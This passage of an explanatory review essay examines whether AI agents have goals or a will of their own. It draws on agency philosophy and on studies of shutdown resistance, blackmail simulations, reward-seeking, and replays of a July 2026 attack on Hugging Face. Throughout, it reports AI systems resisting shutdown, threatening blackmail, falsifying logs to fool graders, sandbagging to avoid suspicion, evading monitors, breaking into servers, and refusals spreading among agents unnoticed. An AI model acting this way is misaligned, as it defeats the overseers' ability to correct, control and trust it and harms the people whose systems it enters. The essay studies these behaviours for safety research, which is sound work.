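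The behavioural test can also give the wrong result, as they show with another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. A change in behaviour is therefore good evidence of intention only if nothing else in the altered situation explains it.

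### Frankfurt on having a will

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set a much higher standard in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He defined a creature's will as the desire that moves it to act, and many animals have one. In his view, persons differ from other creatures because they also care which of their desires moves them. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wants to be moved by his desire to stay clean instead, so when he takes the drug, he acts on a will he does not want to have. The other has the same craving but does not care whether it moves him. Frankfurt called the second addict a wanton, a term he also applied to animals and very young children.

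A wanton can be highly intelligent and plan well. OpenAI's agents seem to be wantons, if they have desires at all. Some of them wrote that the attack was out of bounds and then found a reason to continue, such as that their peers were doing it. They described a conflict between a rule and a task, but expressed no wish about which should win. Even if an agent had expressed such a wish, that would be weak evidence that it had one, because language models learn from a lot of text in which people say such things.

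If a will of its own means goals that a system holds across situations and defends against correction, it is easier to test for than a will in Frankfurt's sense. The two are related, since a system that wanted to keep its present desires would presumably defend them. But the coffee robot also resists being switched off, and it has no desires about its desires. The difference may not matter at first to the person trying to switch the system off. It matters later, because the robot has no reason to resist once it has served the coffee, whereas a system that protects its goals across situations would also resist during its next job.

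### Does the answer depend on who is looking?

All these standards assume that an investigator can say what the system is and what it is trying to do. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that both depend on choices the observer makes. The paper starts from four conditions for agency that other researchers have proposed. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust its actions to pursue that goal. An observer has to make a choice before deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions, and the paper calls the whole set of choices a reference frame.

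One can describe even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as wanting that temperature, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill. Mathematics does little to rule out such descriptions, because very different goals can produce the same behaviour. For example, any behaviour is consistent with valuing every outcome at zero, because a system with that goal has no reason to prefer one action to another. To exclude silly answers, an observer has to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or, as Dennett suggested, useful ones.

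Kenton and colleagues concede that their method depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the investigator leaves out the real goal, the method will label the steps that lead to it as goals instead. Something similar may explain part of the disagreement between OpenAI and METR about the agents' motives. Stolen solutions and inside knowledge of the grader look like two ways to get a higher score, but leaving the score out of the analysis makes them look like rival goals.

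The choice of boundary matters even more in this case. If we treat each agent as a separate system, it is hard to find a goal that an agent served by ruining its own run. The sacrifice makes sense if we treat the whole message board as one system, but the board was not a very coherent agent. OpenAI reports that agents got in one another's way, and quotes a complaint about one that kept blocking another group's work and ignored requests to pause. If we draw the boundary around the entire company, including its staff, training and agents, we get the failed control loop that accident theory describes. So some people who saw an accident and some who saw an agent were looking at different systems.

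Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical and have not yet proved it formally. Even if it is right, not every answer is equally good. A train passenger's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but we can measure it once we choose a frame. Some frames are also more useful than others for a given purpose. A security team deciding what to shut down, for example, needs to draw the boundary around something it can shut down.

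### Are the models only playing a part?

The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues raised a different objection in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A model that has learned from human writing can continue almost any kind of text, so they suggest treating what a chatbot says as the lines of a character. In a guessing game they use as an example, the model says it has thought of an object, answers questions about it and finally names it. Running the last step again can produce a different object that fits all the same answers, because the model had never settled on one. A chatbot's statement that it does not want to be switched off may likewise belong to one of many characters the model could have played.

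The July messages are easy to read this way. Agents gave themselves names, acted as recruiters and coordinators, and sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective". Similar material is common in science fiction.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) treat role-play as an unsolved problem. When researchers tell a model to play a deceptive character, it is unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone or is just following instructions about a fiction. Smith and colleagues also warn that behaviour that looks planned can be a conditioned response. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, and then play in the garden. It may understand that whining misleads its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, conditioning becomes a more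 likely explanation.

On this evidence, OpenAI's agents look less like the dog with the simple habit, because they adjusted their methods to what they thought the grader could see. METR describes agents that correctly worked out that the log files they could edit were not the real record of their runs. Some edited or deleted the files anyway in case it helped.

Role-play explains the tone of the messages better than it explains what the agents achieved. A character in a story can break into a server whenever the plot requires it, but an agent breaking into a real one has to drop the methods that fail and keep those that work, often over hundreds of steps. An agent that does this is choosing actions for their effects, whatever part it is playing. Shanahan and his colleagues themselves warned that a system playing a character with a survival instinct could do real harm if it had the means to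 act.

The objection is much stronger against the idea that the models had a will of their own. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on the same model, with the same weights. Most agents that were active on the board when the attack began to spread joined in, so the tendency was strong. But a few refused, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. OpenAI also says that one cause of the incident was that agents readily adopted goals from one another. This suggests that what an agent pursued depended heavily on what it had just read, rather than on a goal it held across situations.

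### Assigned, learned or its own

The formal accounts help distinguish a system's assigned goal, a learned goal and a will of the system's own. An agent may pursue its assigned goal by means nobody assigned, as the coffee robot would if it stole the beans. If someone told the robot the coffee was already on the table, it would no longer have a reason to steal them.

The clearest example of a learned goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, even when the coin was directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent had not intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, did go after them. The two agents would have looked the same on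 the original levels, because running to the far end also collected the coin. The first agent had learned a goal that nobody gave it, but there is no sign that it would have resisted retraining.

A will of its own requires that resistance as well:

| Kind of goal | What the system pursues | What it does if the assigned task is already complete | What it does if people try to change its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
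| Assigned goal, unassigned means | The task that people gave it | Stops | May resist until it has finished the task |
| Learned goal | An aim that training instilled, in many tasks | Continues if that aim is not yet met | Need not resist |
| Will of its own | Goals that it holds across situations | Continues if those goals are not yet met | Resists, in this task and in others |

### What the agents' mistake about the grader reveals

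A mistake the agents made in the July attack is especially useful for deciding between these descriptions. They wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had obtained their flags, so they spent days trying to hide this when they could simply have submitted the flags. The board included a warning that capturing the flag was "NECESSARY NOT SUFFICIENT". OpenAI calls the effort a "failed metagame", meaning a mistaken attempt to score well by reasoning about how the test worked.

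Because the agents were mistaken, we can separate what they were after from what would have helped them. Their behaviour fitted the grader they had read about, not the one OpenAI was using. It is hard to explain this without something that works like a belief. A thermostat next to a hot lamp also acts on a false reading, but it has only one kind of reading and one response. The agents inferred their false belief from a research paper, and it led them to build easier versions of the target programs, falsify records and search for evidence of how earlier runs had been graded. These projects have little in common except that each would have helped if the belief had been true. By Dennett's standard this is goal-directed behaviour, and it comes about as close to passing the causal test as a record of past events can.

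The mistake also shows how the behavioural test for intention can mislead. The grader was always going to accept a computed flag, so the outcome the agents wanted was already guaranteed, yet they carried on. An investigator who applied the test mechanically would conclude that they did not care whether the grader accepted their flags, when in fact, like Louis, they lacked a crucial piece of information. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the belief-based one for a system that responds optimally to every change in its environment. These agents fell well short of that, so a fair test would have to begin by telling them how the grader worked.

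It is less clear whether the goal was assigned or learned. An agent whose only goal was to get the flag would have stopped once it had the flag. These agents sought the grader's approval, as one would expect if training had taught them to satisfy graders. OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded cheating on unrelated tasks also suggests a learned goal. But the agents had been told that any route other than the specified weakness would fail. An agent that understood its assignment as "pass this test" would have had the same reason to avoid being caught, so their mistake fits both explanations.

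This evidence does not support the claim that the agents had a will of their own. An agent's false belief about a grader can reveal what the agent is trying to get, but not whether it would protect that aim from being changed. When OpenAI closed routes and Hugging Face shut the agents out, they removed ways of pursuing the goal without changing the goal itself. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning was about getting a pass from an automated grader, though the falsified records could look like resistance to human oversight. We don't know what the agents would have done if someone had tried to retrain them.

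### Studying deviance without assuming a mind

Researchers can also study such behaviour without settling what kind of goal lay behind it. Lemieux and Abouzeid call the systems "deviant", meaning that they broke a rule held by a particular audience, which might be the user, the developer or the owner of a computer that the agent broke into. These audiences can disagree, so the researchers record whose rule each agent broke. They avoid "crime" because it implies intent. They also avoid "misalignment", which they regard as the developers' own word, because it draws attention away from everyone else who might have prevented the harm, such as the operators of software registries.

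Deviance in this sense is not always bad. In an experiment at Anthropic, one Claude agent declined to invent new ways for a model to misbehave. Other agents that shared its notebook then declined too, and the staff did not notice for three days. The agents deviated from what the researchers wanted by refusing to do something questionable.

The study covers 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026. For each, Lemieux and Abouzeid rate separately how confident one can be that an autonomous agent acted and how confident one can be about why:

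| Incident | Confidence that an agent did it | Confidence about why |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | High | Medium, because the motive is in dispute |
| Anthropic's four incidents | High | Medium, because Anthropic revised its explanation |
| OpenAI model that used a leaked key to look for earnings data, failed, and made up nine figures | High | Low |
| Blog post by an agent attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code | Low | Low |
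| Economics experiments in which pricing programs kept prices high without any agreement | High | High |

Only the pricing experiments score high on both, and they took place under controlled conditions.

Because of this separation, nobody had to reconsider which model had done what when Anthropic changed its explanation in September. A package registry can use the established facts to keep out malicious packages while researchers are still arguing about motives. The separation also discourages investigators from taking a chain of thought at face value. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat a chain of thought as sociologists treat an offender's account of a crime, as something to explain rather than a reliable report of the motive.

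Their approach is less neutral about goals than it seems. It centres on the idea that an agent finds the approved route to its goal blocked and substitutes another. We can only call something a substitute route if we know what goal it was meant to reach, so the description already assumes goal-directed behaviour. They also write that the systems acted without intent in the criminal-law sense. That may well be true, but they decline to ask about minds, so they cannot establish it. By Ward and colleagues' less demanding definition, several of the same acts were probably intentional.

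The approach also leaves open what the same system would do in other settings. If OpenAI's agents were only using forbidden means to pursue an assigned task, solvable tasks and a permitted way to give up should remove much of the problem. If they had learned to satisfy graders, similar behaviour could appear wherever their work is scored. A system with a will of its own might behave well until nobody was watching. All three would count as deviant after a break-in. Lemieux and Abouzeid's collection cannot show which is most likely, because it contains only departures that somebody noticed and disclosed, and no cases of agents following the rules under the same pressure.

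## Can experiments tell a mistake from a purpose?

An experimenter can put a model through the same situation again with one thing changed. If clearer instructions make the unwanted behaviour disappear, the model had probably misunderstood. If the behaviour still serves the same end after the instructions or obstacles change, a purpose becomes more likely. One of the most closely argued questions is whether AI models let people switch them off, which matters here because a system with a will of its own would defend itself against correction.

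### The shutdown dispute

In July 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. Palisade gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that its computer was going to shut down before it could finish. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sometimes disabled the shutdown program. Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model cannot both finish its problems and accept a shutdown. Palisade therefore told the models to accept shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of tests. Sabotage became more common when Palisade moved the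 instruction to the system prompt, where developers put their own rules, even though OpenAI trains its models to give those rules priority over a user's.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test, mainly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, described in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025). The model had to run a command to receive each task, and the third task came with a warning that running the command again would shut the machine down. The team counted the model as compliant only if it then ran the command immediately. Looking at a file first or trying to save its answers counted as a failure. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, so the two teams' rates are not comparable.

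| What the team told the model | How often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, and the way to comply is to keep asking for tasks | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| The original instructions, with the shutdown after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

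Each row is based on about 1,000 runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown either, and they too complied when the shutdown came after the task. This last condition is the most informative, because a system that wanted to keep running would have as much reason to resist after the maths as during it, while one that only wanted to finish the maths would have no reason to resist afterwards.

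Gemini's chain of thought suggests another source of confusion. In a third of the failures under the original instructions, it included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. In the discussion below the post, the DeepMind team compares this to an escape room where a player who has just found the key hears a voice say that taking it will end the game early, and suspects that the announcement is another puzzle. The team concluded that the test showed "accident risk", meaning harm from ambiguous instructions that neither the user nor the model intended. The team did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but thought this test was too noisy to detect one.

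The clarified prompt changed two things at once, however. It established which instruction took priority, and it explained how to comply, because in some failed runs the model had done nothing, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. So we can't tell how much of the rise from 84% to 100% came from the new priority. Palisade's clarified wording also worked less well than DeepMind's when the DeepMind team tried it in its own test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda see this as more evidence that the result depends on wording. It also means that a model may disobey an instruction that looks clear to the person who wrote it. One reader doubted that the original warning was ambiguous, arguing that a student told before a quiz to let someone take his pen would hardly hide it.

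The two teams were closer on motive than the argument suggests. Palisade had tested for a survival drive by warning models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again". Resistance to shutdown rose substantially in every model tested, but the researchers thought the models had probably recognised the story as fiction. They told a reader that a survival drive did not seem to them a good explanation. Another reader rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule, under which the model earned points for its task until the shutdown notice arrived and after that only for shutting down. Under that rule, the "never run again" warning made no appreciable difference. The reader guessed that the models were behaving as if a hidden grader would mark them.

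The teams' readers still disagreed about how worrying it is for a model to resist shutdown in order to finish a job. One critic of the DeepMind post argued that this is exactly the danger, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that is still running. Even a model with no inborn wish to survive can therefore work out, in each new task, that it had better not let anyone stop it. The DeepMind side replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. It described a model that takes up whatever goal its prompt contains as "a powerful and dangerous tool", which people can restrain with another sentence in the prompt, and a model that carries a goal from one context to the next as "a dangerous agent in its own right". The critic answered that nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. The shutdown test can't settle this, because it covers only one shortcut, which the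 instructions name.

### Later shutdown tests

Palisade later extended its test to thirteen models. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when the researchers wrote that shutdown should take priority "over literally any other instruction".

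Thorstad points out that the test involves no significant harm, that it is one study of one task, and that the problem is largely confined to a single model. On his reading, DeepMind's results suggest that clearer requests would remove the remaining problem. He may be right, but DeepMind tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, so its re-run provides no direct evidence about Grok 4, the model in which the problem persisted longest.

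A test from October 2026 examined another innocent explanation for an agent's failure to stop, which is that it doubts who sent the request. A stop message may come from the person in charge or from an attacker who has planted it in a file the agent reads, and a careful agent should obey only the first. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models a tool for checking whether a stop request carried the operator's signature. They took recordings of unfinished work, some from two standard benchmarks and some from real developers' sessions, and inserted six different stop requests at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and 1.4% on the developers' sessions.

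Much of the disobedience in a simpler version of the test seems to have been caution. Claude Fable 5 kept working after 23% of stop requests on Terminal-Bench when it had no way to check them, but it always stopped when it had a signature tool for checking them. It had also ignored 31 of 32 fake requests that the researchers planted in data. Gemini 3.1 Pro disregarded genuine requests much less often, but it obeyed 26 of the 32 fakes. The version with the signature tool also spelled out how to stop, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement.

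The remaining failures are mixed. On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason for carrying on was that the request looked suspicious. Most of these cases came from one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, which rarely used the tool that would have settled its doubt. In the developers' sessions, agents had confirmed that the request was genuine in about 61% of the failures, and these cases made up less than 1% of all tests there. Some failures in those sessions were slips, in which an agent agreed to stop and then chose the action for postponing. Others look more purposeful. Kimi K3 verified a shutdown request and postponed it because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". In another test, it treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to finish quickly. The purpose in these cases was to complete the assigned job. Biyani and colleagues had a second model sort the stated reasons,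 and they warn that these labels do not establish why the agents acted as they did.

### Blackmail, chimpanzees and missing controls

The best-known experiment of this kind is a simulation that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 read fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Ambiguous instructions do not explain this so easily because, according to a passage that a reader quoted in the DeepMind discussion, most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the replacement system shared their priorities. Lynch and colleagues tentatively attributed the blackmail to a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up.

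Follow-up simulations by Anthropic (2026) covered models from six developers and aimed to describe what researchers find when they "actively look for" such misbehaviour. This kind of search can prove that a behaviour is possible, but it can't show how common it is or why it happens unless the researchers also report the situations in which nothing went wrong.

Twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) that much research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, repeats a mistake made in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers tried to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers who had raised such animals almost as their own children collected anecdotes like this one without asking how often a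 striking combination would occur by chance.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that chimpanzees could learn language, and he named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. He recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", sixteen signs, was a jumbled, repetitive request for an orange. Nim may have just kept signing until he got the treat, which would explain the sequence at least as well as grammar does.

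Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in the work on scheming. They say researchers get excited about a startling hypothesis, rely on vivid transcripts, use too few control conditions, and do not make clear what would count against their claim. In one study they discuss, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered, and some models disabled an oversight mechanism to do so. The prompt demanded the goal so insistently that it is hard to call it the models' own. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

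The experiments in the shutdown dispute were fairly well controlled. Palisade varied its prompts from the start, and DeepMind added a condition that shut the model down after its task, the kind of control that Terrace brought to the study of apes. Summerfield and colleagues liken Nim's behaviour to reward hacking. Once it was clear that Nim was only signing for an orange, little remained of the claim about language. The claim that an AI agent was scheming may fail in the same way if the agent turns out to be doing whatever earns its reward, but the agent can still break into somebody's server.

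### Do the errors point the same way?

One way to look for a purpose is to repeat a task many times. An agent that pursues the wrong aim should miss in the same direction each time, whereas one that blunders should miss in all directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made this into a measurement, using a standard result in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around that average. The study's main measure is variance divided by total error. It equals 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no common direction.

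In an invented example, three office agents should each order 10 boxes of paper a week:

| Agent | Orders over four weeks | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| B | 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| C | 11, 15, 11, 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

Agents A and B are equally bad at the job. Someone investigating A would look for the reason it wants more paper. B has no such reason, and averaging several of its orders would fix the problem.

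Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this sum to multiple-choice questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires, mostly taking at least 30 samples for each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even when they compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers expect capable AI systems to cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and think these systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

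That forecast drew sharp criticism. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the ratio has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A system with tiny errors scores as highly incoherent if those errors are scatter, however competently it might act against people's interests, while a broken program that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion. Replying to the first critique, a member of the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had confused people and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment. The Hot Mess paper now calls its measure "error-incoherence".

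The result also depends on what researchers measure. The methods OpenAI's agents used in July varied a great deal, but most of them served to get a cheated answer past the grader, so researchers would find more variance if they scored the methods than if they scored their purpose.

Hägele and colleagues say their forecast may fail when a training objective does not match what the developers intended. Such a mismatch can add to a model's bias, and they worry that this bias will come to dominate the error as models improve. They believe their own tasks had no serious mismatch. OpenAI had rewarded cheating in some of its training tasks, so the July attack falls under this exception. The study is therefore better evidence about genuine mistakes on hard problems than about agents that have learned to cheat.

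### Setting the grader against the developer

It is unclear from the July attack whether the agents sought the grader's approval because their task required it or because training had taught them to. A grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so a model trying to satisfy the grader looks like one trying to satisfy the developer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by giving models false beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the developer wants.

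Writing those wishes into the prompt does not work well because models recognise the test. In one transcript, a model decided that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The Apollo Research and OpenAI researchers therefore trained the models further on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides that described the wishes as fact. The documents described only what each party preferred, so the models had no AI behaviour to copy.

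Their first attempts failed in an instructive way. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictitious European law on programming style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and it adopted the style. To block such inferences, the researchers made the parties disagree. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader preferred style *f* and the developer preferred the opposite, and a second copy to believe the reverse. The basic measure is the difference between the copies:

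gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants it) − (rate of *f* when the developer wants it)

The gap is near zero for a model that ignores both parties, large and positive for one that serves the grader, and negative for one that serves the developer. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

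They then tested versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
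| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and its developer did not, and dishonest when it believed the opposite. Ambiguous instructions can't easily explain this, and neither can random error, which would have affected both copies alike. The model's behaviour followed its beliefs about the grader much more closely after more reinforcement learning. In a separate test, an openly available OpenAI model that had learned to reward-hack shifted towards the grader by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

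This is the clearest experimental evidence that training can instil a goal of satisfying graders. It comes from o3 without its safety training, mostly on coding tasks, so it makes the same explanation more plausible for the July agents but doesn't prove it. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some further aim from retraining, and only the second motive would amount to a will of its own. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish the two, because both would produce the same gap.

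### What a chain of thought can prove

Højmark and colleagues built their test around behaviour partly because models do not always write down their reasons. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in some transcripts they took such actions without mentioning the grader. The researchers also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the chain of thought mentioned grading.

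Models' explanations after the fact are even less reliable. When Palisade asked the models it tested to explain their actions, one claimed to have followed instructions "to override shutdown", though it had received the opposite instruction. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers added a hint about the answer to a question. Models often switched to the hinted answer, but mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of these cases.

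An omission of this kind need not be a lie. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got the bias past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people, with no notion of a monitor. A chain of thought that shows no sign of a plan would be consistent with either explanation. Smith and colleagues recommend testing the model in closely related situations that differ in what it has reason to believe, to see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

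Written reasoning is much stronger evidence when it explains behaviour that would otherwise make no sense. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution. It had written that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Without that sentence, an investigator would have seen an ordinary, slightly flawed answer. The reasoning of OpenAI's agents in July is similarly valuable because it connects the false records to a belief about the grader. Investigators can therefore learn much more about motive from an incriminating chain of thought than from an innocent one.

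This kind of evidence is also getting weaker. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might deteriorate. In December the institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, and recent models evaded a monitor that watched only their actions more often than older models did. It concluded that no other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

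### Incidents outside the laboratory

Since models may behave differently when they suspect a test, some researchers have looked for cases in ordinary use. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Each incident had to score at least five out of nine for clear evidence, and the researchers assumed a mundane error wherever one could explain the case. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so more discussion does not seem to explain the whole increase.

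Assuming mundane error by default guards against the ape researchers' habit of seeing the most interesting explanation first, but it also means that a deliberate act disguised as a blunder will be taken for one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as misalignment combined with concealment, but some of their 698 cases show only one of the two. People post transcripts because something striking happened, and nobody knows how many uneventful conversations there were for each one posted. The collection therefore shows that such behaviour occurs outside experiments, but not how often.

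In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published the broadest assessment of the experiments themselves, a review of 19 studies. Three of the reviewers independently graded each study on whether it measured what it meant to measure, whether it covered the whole ability or tendency in question, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. Differences were settled by majority vote. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which means that it points towards the danger but has serious gaps. The rating is not an estimate of probability.

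Like strategic deception, reward hacking and self-preservation were rated weakly plausible. The evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, partly because the tests could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. Two studies of whether systems can copy themselves had conflicting results. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the models that broke into Hugging Face and the later versions of these experiments. Its authors also suspect that their sample favours striking positive results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

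No study did well on whether its findings would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues doubt this can be fully fixed, because realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviours may be too risky for responsible researchers to run. AISI's open-internet test in July is an example of that risk.

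## Do re-runs of the incidents point to the setting or to the model?

Researchers have rebuilt parts of the July attack with other models to find out what produced the agents' behaviour. If the behaviour disappears when they change the task, the instructions or the other agents involved, the setting explains much of it. If it persists, the model is probably disposed to act that way, which makes a learned goal more plausible.

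An incident can be due to both the setting and the model. A glass breaks on a stone floor but not on a carpet, while a rubber ball survives on both, so the outcome depends on both the object and the floor. To see both effects, an experimenter has to test one model in several settings and several models in the same setting. An agent that behaves well after a change of setting may still misbehave if the original setting is restored.

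### Seventy agents and a message board

News reports about AI agent incidents usually name a cause, and researchers can test that claim by rebuilding the incident with and without that cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) did this offline for 96 incidents, in 108 versions, in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database in 2025, reportedly because its development work shared that database with the live site. When the incident was rebuilt, current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions, but never did so in the control, where the software tests used a temporary database. Across all 108 versions, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the blamed cause and in at most 1% without it.

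The team re-ran the July attack with 70 agents, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, in separate containers on an offline network. Half could not finish their task because, according to a note in their workspace, the key they needed had gone to another agent by mistake. A configuration file listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade using it. All 35 of the stuck agents read other agents' posts, and 11 posted requests for their key, the first about a minute into the run. In the control, the board was still running but the file listed a read-only copy of some software instead, and none of the 70 agents posted.

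The difference between the runs shows that one line in a file was enough to start the communication. Being stuck also seems to have mattered, since none of the 233 agents that held keys across the runs ever opened the board, so no agent got a key from another.

Asking for help on a listed board is hardly misconduct, however. Another run, with 100 agents, added a rule against messaging other workers, and 39 of the 50 stuck agents posted anyway. The prompt in that run also contained a sentence about scoring, so we can't compare the rate directly with the 11 in 35. The team could not rebuild the escape from the sandbox, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's own systems, so the experiment covers how the agents came to talk to one another but not the attack.

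Wang and colleagues conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on its environment and task. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the five models explained 2%. But these percentages depend on how much each factor varied in the study, and the five recent models differed much less than the incidents, which ranged from deleted photos to mistaken payments. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of the 51 versions in which none of the five had caused it.

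The team also replayed the first harmful step in 208 sessions that had ended in harm. The same model chose again five times, first with nothing changed and then with a single edit. In 118 sessions, at least one edit removed much of the harm. The most effective edits removed the task's request for the step or the pressure to take it, or added a warning about the danger. In 42 other sessions, the model kept choosing the harmful step despite every edit, including a warning immediately beforehand. Two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accounted for 37 of these 42 sessions.

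Most of these incidents also differed from the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents often wrote that Hugging Face was off limits and then continued. A second model read 164 of the harmful sessions and found none in which the agent had named the danger before acting.

### The attack in four steps

In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) got closer to the attack itself by splitting the incident into four steps and building a separate test for each. They ran each test 64 times on several publicly available models.

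First, an agent had to fill in missing blood test results from online files it could not open. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, tried in all 64 runs to misuse the package store to reach the internet, and in seven it left files in the store. Its output included reservations about hacking in only two runs, and it went ahead in both, but in 47 runs its output raised the concern that making up the data would be dishonest.

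In the second test, an agent was missing a file and could see notes suggesting that other agents had similar files. Few agents asked for help, whichever model they ran on. When the researchers added one line telling the agents that they had been trained to collaborate effectively with other agents, requests for help became much more common.

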